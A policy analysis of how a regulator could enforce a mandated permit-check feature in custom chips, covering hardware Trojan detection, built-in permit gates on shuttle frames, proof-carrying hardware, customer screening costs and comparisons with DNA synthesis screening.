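A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip, such as a hidden kill switch or a circuit that leaks a key. Researchers have spent about two decades looking for them, and some of their methods could help with the non-bypass test.

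Many of these methods look for rarely active logic, because an attacker wants a Trojan to stay inactive during ordinary testing, as the survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) explains. A second path around a permit check may also be rarely active, so such a search might find it. These searches now work on large netlists. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) ran on netlists with up to 9.87 million nodes and was the only method in its comparison to work reliably on every netlist with several million nodes.

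Trojan detection can be very accurate when the source code is available. *TrojanLoC* (2025) reports scores of 0.98 to 0.99 for identifying designs with Trojans, where 1 means no missed Trojans and no false alarms. But its method works on source code, which operators of closed shuttles don't necessarily receive. A trained detector also gives a probability rather than the proof or counterexample that a model checker gives.

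A chip can lack a mandated feature without containing anything suspicious. An ordinary motor controller from 2020, for example, has no permit checker, but it also has no hidden logic or Trojan, so a search for malicious additions would correctly find nothing.

The best public test on finished chips also concerns a different task, finding where a chip differs from its layout file. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into two teams. The red team added or replaced ten cells in the layout file of each of four real chips, leaving the silicon unchanged. The blue team thinned the chips from the back, photographed the cells with an electron microscope and looked for the differences.

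| Node | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time for imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 58 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 40 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It missed three replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the images were least sharp relative to cell size. The team thought machine learning could probably catch these too, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The 517 false alarms, many caused by dust and debris, are a small share of all cells, but someone would have to check each one.

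Puschner and colleagues assumed that the factory might be dishonest and checked whether the chip matched a trusted layout. A shuttle operator can trust the factory but not necessarily the customer's layout, and has no approved original to compare that layout with. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often an operator would notice a missing feature.

The method would be useful after an operator had approved a layout, when an inspector could photograph a chip taken from a drone and confirm that it was made from that layout. Cells at 130 and 180 nm are larger than any in the study, which should help, although the 90 nm chip produced more false alarms than the 65 nm one. The inspection destroys the chip and takes a day or two, so it suits spot checks better than routine screening.

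### Supplying the block instead of looking for it

An operator that puts the required circuit into every chip doesn't have to search for it. Efabless did something similar, for convenience rather than safety, by putting customers' circuits inside its Caravel frame, which took up almost half of an 18.7 mm² die.

The frame contained the contact pads, the power supply connections, a clock and a small RISC-V processor with 1.5 kilobytes of memory. The customer's circuit connected to the outside through 38 programmable pins, and either the processor or the customer's circuit could control each pin. The processor could also exchange data with the customer's circuit and monitor or drive 128 of its signals. Another pin could switch an external power supply for the customer's area on and off.

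Such a frame could carry a mandated feature. The operator would add an approved permit checker and place an AND gate in front of every pin that the law covers. If u is whatever signal the customer's circuit sends, the pin receives

y = u AND p.

When p is 0, y is 0 whatever the value of u. The operator could therefore prove once, for the frame, that the feature cannot be bypassed, and never analyse a customer's design. It would only have to confirm that the frame was unchanged, as ChipFoundry already does, and that the customer's circuit had no other output path.

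Caravel as built doesn't do this. It lets the customer's circuit drive pins directly. Its processor runs whatever program the owner puts in the external memory, so the owner could easily replace a permit check in software. The checker would have to be a fixed circuit, which would take up space on the chip. Analogue designs would also need something other than an AND gate, because their signals aren't simply on or off.

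Efabless customers could avoid the processor by choosing OpenFrame, which the company's *This is a guide on how to use OpenFrame* describes as little more than the pads, a reset circuit and a memory with a 32-bit project number. They then got about 15 mm² instead of 10, and full control of 44 pins. OpenFrame is still available, according to ChipFoundry's *openframe_user_project*. Customers of wafer.space can even draw the pads themselves. Tiny Tapeout is closer to Caravel, since its designs reach the outside through a shared switch, called a multiplexer, where each design has its own address. That switch would be a natural place for a permit gate.

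An operator that uses a frame still has to decide which pins to lock. The pads carry voltages, and the frame can't detect whether they connect to a motor, a lamp or another chip. Locking every pin would force a student to get a permit for a blinking light, while locking only the pins of drone controllers would require the operator to know which customers were making them. The frame also doesn't affect chips from other operators, or the stock microcontrollers that would do the same job.

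### Asking the designer for a proof

Another possibility is to make the designer prove that the chip obeys the rule, an approach called proof-carrying hardware. It comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s method in which the programmer supplies a proof that a program is safe to run. The hardware version was originally meant for FPGAs, whose owners load new circuits from suppliers they may not trust.

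Isenberg and Wehrheim's version uses the same kind of invariant as the motor example. The designer and the recipient first agree on a property, such as "no output without a permit". The designer runs a model checker until it finds a suitable F, then sends F with the design as the proof. For the motor controller, the whole proof would be "t = 0". The recipient then builds its own model of the design and tests the three requirements.

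Proving the 128-bit multiplier took 20.5 hours, but checking the proof took 0.17 seconds. The proofs for the multipliers were under 1.5 kilobytes. The advantage was smaller on five problems from a model-checking competition, where checking was about 3 to 680 times faster than proving. Even the slowest check took only 23 seconds on computers from 2014.

The recipient has to trust only its own checking program and its own model, not the designer or the designer's software. A false proof fails one of the three requirements. If someone alters the proof or the design and all three still hold, the property is still true of the design that arrived. At a shuttle, the operator should therefore extract the netlist from the layout file it will actually send to the foundry, and identify the wires for p and y itself.

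This arrangement leaves most of the work to the customer, who knows the circuit best. For a small controller, the model checker would probably find the proof without help. Larger designs may need an interactive theorem prover, in which people write the main steps and the computer checks them. *CircuitProver* (2026) notes that this still takes substantial human effort, and uses AI agents to write the proofs instead. A hobbyist could reasonably let such a system write the proof, because the operator's check would reject a faulty one.

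No shuttle operator currently asks for such proofs, and the research has mainly dealt with whether a circuit matches its specification, not whether it complies with legal rules. Someone would have to write the rule as a precise property and decide which customers must prove that their designs have it. If that depended on the stated use, a customer who said a motor controller was for a fan would be exempt.

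## What could close the gap, and what would be lost?

A regulator could try to stop people from ordering chips without a mandated feature by checking customers, storing layout files, requiring a standard block on every chip, controlling masks or testing finished devices. Testing finished devices suits the drone example best because it works whatever chip is inside. Checking customers would cost little but stop few people, while checking designs would cost much more and often couldn't settle whether the law covers a chip.

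### How many designs are there to check?

Tiny Tapeout's 1,964 designs from January to November 2026 went onto 11 chips across only six shuttles. The other open services take larger designs, but far fewer of them. The first wafer.space run had 40 slots, according to wafer.space, so its two runs with 2026 deadlines come to about 80. ChipFoundry's three runs add 120 if each has 40 slots, as Efabless's did. If IHP and Cadence add another 100, which is a guess, the open services took in roughly 2,000 small designs and 300 larger ones in 2026.

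Companies that make DNA to order already check some customers, so their costs are a useful guide. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) reports a study by Acelas and colleagues, who put the cost of a manual check at $14.04, or just under 16 minutes at their assumed wage of $54 an hour. The design review times in the table are guesses of one hour for a small design and 40 hours for one that fills a die.

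| Check | Number a year | Time for each | Total hours | Cost at $54 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, for every design | 2,300 | 16 minutes | 600 | $32,000 |
| Customer, for larger designs only | 300 | 16 minutes | 80 | $4,200 |
| Review of small designs | 2,000 | 1 hour | 2,000 | $108,000 |
| Review of larger designs | 300 | 40 hours | 12,000 | $648,000 |

The reviews would add $54 to a Tiny Tapeout design that costs a few hundred dollars, and about $2,200 to a wafer.space slot that costs $3,000 to $8,000. Chip engineers usually earn more than $54 an hour, so the real cost would be higher. Software could reduce it. In the LOCA tests, recovering readable code for a small processor cost about $6. At that price, recovering code for a year's small designs would cost $12,000, though someone would still have to read the results.

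Ordinary commercial designs are far more numerous. TSMC alone manufactured 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, across all nodes. Counterpoint Research expected nodes of 28 nm and older to bring in 36% of that year's revenue at foundries that make only other companies' designs. If 5,000 of TSMC's products were at those nodes, reviewing each for 40 hours would take about 115 people a year. Many of these products are repeat orders, which would need only one review, but commercial chips can be far larger than anything on a shuttle.

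Checking TSMC's 534 customers would be much easier, taking fewer than three people even at a full day per customer. A government could therefore extend customer screening to the whole industry, but it could thoroughly review designs for only a small part of it.

### Checking the customers

The shuttle operator would have to check customers, since it takes their orders. Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. The best model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for human screeners, and cut the cost to $1.18 a customer, including a person's review of its report. At that price, checking the customer behind each of the 2,300 designs would cost about $2,700.

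Hobbyists are harder to check than biologists, though, because the models checked institutions, email domains, publications and sanctions lists, and most hobbyists have no institution or publications. The models also missed more warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers, largely because researchers there often use personal accounts, as hobbyists do everywhere. Screening would catch someone on a sanctions list who ordered under their own name, but not someone with a clean record who wanted to break a new law.

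An operator could check only customers who order many dies, which would exempt most customers. A Tiny Tapeout customer gets one shared chip with each kit, so equipping a fleet of drones this way would be impractical, while a wafer.space customer gets 1,000 dies. Limiting the checks to larger designs would cut the work to about 80 hours a year. Operators should probably do this anyway, because they already have to avoid supplying sanctioned customers.

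### Keeping the layout files

A register of tapeouts would record who ordered each design and what they said it was for, and would keep the layout file. It wouldn't block any order, but if police took a chip from a crashed drone, they could find out who had ordered it. Regulators could also retest old files as testing software improved.

The investigator would first have to identify the chip. The identification memory on Tiny Tapeout's chips is a good model. It holds only 256 bytes, including a checksum that reveals errors. Without something similar, the investigator would have to photograph the chip and compare it with every stored layout.

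Storage would cost very little, since a year's 2,300 files, at a gigabyte each, would fit on one hard drive. Protecting unpublished designs from thieves and competitors would cost more. The register could reduce that risk by holding only a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The operator would keep the file itself and hand it over under a court order. The law would also have to specify who takes over the files if an operator closes, as Efabless did.

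### Supplying the block and controlling the masks

An operator that adds a permit checker to every chip doesn't have to trust its customers. Tiny Tapeout already puts its own circuits on shared chips. The map of its SKY 26b chip, from spring 2026, shows a controller, switches, an identification memory and a test circuit alongside the customers' designs.

The main drawback is the space a permit checker would take up. The student encryption design described earlier would take up about 0.26 mm² at 180 nm, and a permit checker has to verify signatures, which usually takes more logic. If it needed three times the area, it would fill 6% of the space inside the standard ring of a full wafer.space slot, but almost half of the space inside the ring of a quarter slot. Every customer would lose that space, including those whose chips only play music. The checker would also have no effect on stock microcontrollers.

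Mask makers could enforce the other measures. Some foundries make their own masks, and others buy them from specialists such as Photronics. A law could bar both from making a mask set until the operator had registered every design on it. This would take little work, since Tiny Tapeout's designs for 2026 needed only six mask sets, and it would catch an operator that skipped registration. However, a mask maker would have trouble spotting a missing feature, because it receives the combined shapes of a whole shuttle without the customers' netlists and probably without their names.

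### Testing the finished drone

A law could instead require that drones on sale be unable to take off without a valid permit. An inspector would buy a drone and try to fly it without one. This test works whether the controller is a microcontroller, an FPGA or a custom chip, and nobody has to guess from a layout whether a motor controller is for a drone or a fan. Buying 100 drones a year at $1,000 each and spending a day testing each one would cost about $143,000 at the wage used above. That is less than a quarter of the estimate for reviewing the open channel's larger designs, and the testing would cover chips from every foundry.

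A flight test proves less than an analysis of the circuit, because a drone might stay grounded in the test and still contain a way around the permit check. For models that sell in large numbers, the regulator could also ask the manufacturer for a proof that nothing bypasses the check.

The larger gap is home-built drones, which inspectors can't buy because nobody sells them. The authorities would have to find and punish people who fly them without permits. A register might help trace a drone's chip afterwards, if the chip was custom.

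### How DNA suppliers screen orders

The DNA synthesis business resembles a chip shuttle in that a small number of factories work from customers' files. A laboratory sends a DNA sequence as a file to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it back. Suppliers that screen orders check the customer and compare the sequence with a database of known dangerous ones.

Customer checks, record-keeping and independent testing of the screening software would all carry over to chips, but the database of sequences would not. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. Nobody has a comparable list of hazardous circuits, and a piece of a smallpox genome is a warning sign whoever orders it, unlike a motor controller. DNA screening also looks for dangerous content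 in an order, whereas enforcing a mandated feature would mean checking whether it is missing. A regulator could publish a list of required blocks, but would still have to know which chips needed them.

DNA is also harder to replace than a custom chip. IFP points out that nobody can easily make gene-length DNA at home, and that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. Someone who can't get a custom motor controller can use a $2 microcontroller. The benefits of screening differ too. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory DNA screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits per £1 spent, mostly by reducing the risk of a pandemic. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security projects, but the figure comes from other organisations. There seems to be no similar estimate for chips, and anyone making one would have to assume far less harm from each missed order.

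Even for DNA, screening is only partly compulsory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone with US federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

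Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the U.S. Commerce Department to write screening regulations. By mid-November, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a similar one in the House. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act would also require screening, but the EU was still debating it in July, according to The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures*.

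Biosecurity experts see other gaps too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy covers only new DNA-printing machines, not the many that laboratories already own (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). A chip law would have the same problem with old microcontrollers. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties.

A ministry that pays for shared runs could make customer checks a condition of funding, much as the German research ministry set terms for IHP's chips. This could work for some chips, but wafer.space's customers mostly pay for their own, so the condition would rarely apply to them.

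### What the chip industry objects to

US chip companies have already asked BIS to exempt shared wafer runs from the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which covers only advanced nodes. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told BIS that a shared run usually makes a few hundred dies of each design, too few to support AI applications, and that the rule imposes a substantial burden for every submission. As a fallback if BIS insisted on some control, the association proposed a partial exemption for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each run.

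This argument is good for large-scale AI computing, but it fails for a law on drones, because 600 motor controllers are enough for 150 drones with four motors each. A wafer.space slot provides 1,000 dies, so it would exceed the 600-die limit anyway. The burden also depends on what the law requires. A $1.18 customer check would be trivial, but 40 hours of review could make a small run unaffordable.

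The association also warned that US export rules cause customers to switch to foreign suppliers. This objection is stronger at old nodes, where customers can choose from many more foundries.

DNA manufacturers have taken the opposite position. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter, signed by leaders of American DNA companies, that asks for mandatory screening. Many of these companies already screen, and a mandate would impose the same costs on competitors that don't. No shuttle operator would gain this advantage from a mandate, because they all do so little screening now.

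If BIS had to review thousands of student designs, it would have less time to look for another case like Sophgo's. CSIS already questioned in 2025 whether the agency could effectively enforce its AI chip and foundry rules.

### If some countries don't take part

Foundries that work at 180 nm or below operate in at least 13 countries and territories: the United States, Germany, France, Italy, Israel, Russia, India, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia. This rough count probably leaves some out. A treaty covering all of them is hard to imagine because Russia is under sanctions and China is the target of many US chip controls.

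The main open services are much more concentrated. They use factories in the United States, Singapore and Germany, so three governments could regulate nearly all of them. A customer who wanted to avoid the rules would have to find a broker or foundry elsewhere, usually sign a confidentiality agreement and probably pay more. That would discourage many individuals, but not a company with money. Operators could also move if a foundry in another country would take their orders.

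Screening DNA orders can be useful even if some suppliers don't take part. IFP's model suggests that screening does little until more than half of suppliers participate, then quickly becomes effective. IFP aims for 80%. The model assumes that criminals can't easily tell which suppliers screen. Shuttle customers can tell which operators screen, because operators publish their tests and most of their terms, so a gap in coverage would probably do more damage than it does for DNA.

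Conditions on access to a large market may spread safeguards abroad more effectively than a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US purchasing requirements could do this for DNA screening. IFP cites a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. For chips, another advantage of regulating the device is that a country could require every imported drone to pass the flight test, wherever the controller came from.

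### What open access is worth

Screening would cost beginners money and delay their designs. Open Silicon SG, a group in Singapore, is running chip design workshops at the city's ArtScience Museum. The last is on 6 December 2026, the day before the designs are due at Tiny Tapeout, so even a week's review would make them miss the run. The *SSCS “PICO” Open-Source Chipathon*, a contest run by an IEEE society for chip designers, takes teams from a specification to a finished design on GlobalFoundries' open kit. Organisers could submit designs earlier, but teachers would have to schedule their courses around the reviews.

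Researchers would also face awkward questions about how their chips might be used. The second wafer.space run includes µTheia, a chip that recognises patterns of movement in the signal from a special camera. It could help a robot avoid people or a drone follow them, so a reviewer would have to trust the designer's account of its purpose or delay a legitimate project.

Open kits also have a security benefit that a mandate might depend on. People who rely on a permit checker or a proof-checking chip need to know that the factory made the circuit they approved. The microscope tests described earlier required the layout file, which is normally confidential on a closed process.

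The first wafer.space run included Cloneless1, an encryption chip that comes closer to what such a checker would need. It derives a long-term secret from tiny physical differences between chips, and its designers intend the secret to resist tampering. Since the design and the process rules are public, an independent laboratory could compare the finished chip with the published files. Publication lets people who don't trust the manufacturer look for faults, though it doesn't prove that the design is secure.

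OpenTitan, the security chip that Petrie and colleagues suggest as a starting point for their guarantee processor, is only partly open. Its source code is public, but commercial versions use confidential manufacturing kits and some proprietary blocks. Outsiders can study the logic but cannot compare the whole chip with a public layout.

Strict screening could obstruct these projects, because many export questionnaires include questions about encryption. A regulator could reduce the harm by letting customers publish their designs instead of depositing them in a confidential register. Students and most researchers would lose little, since many already publish, and companies with trade secrets could use the register. The regulator would get the layout file either way.
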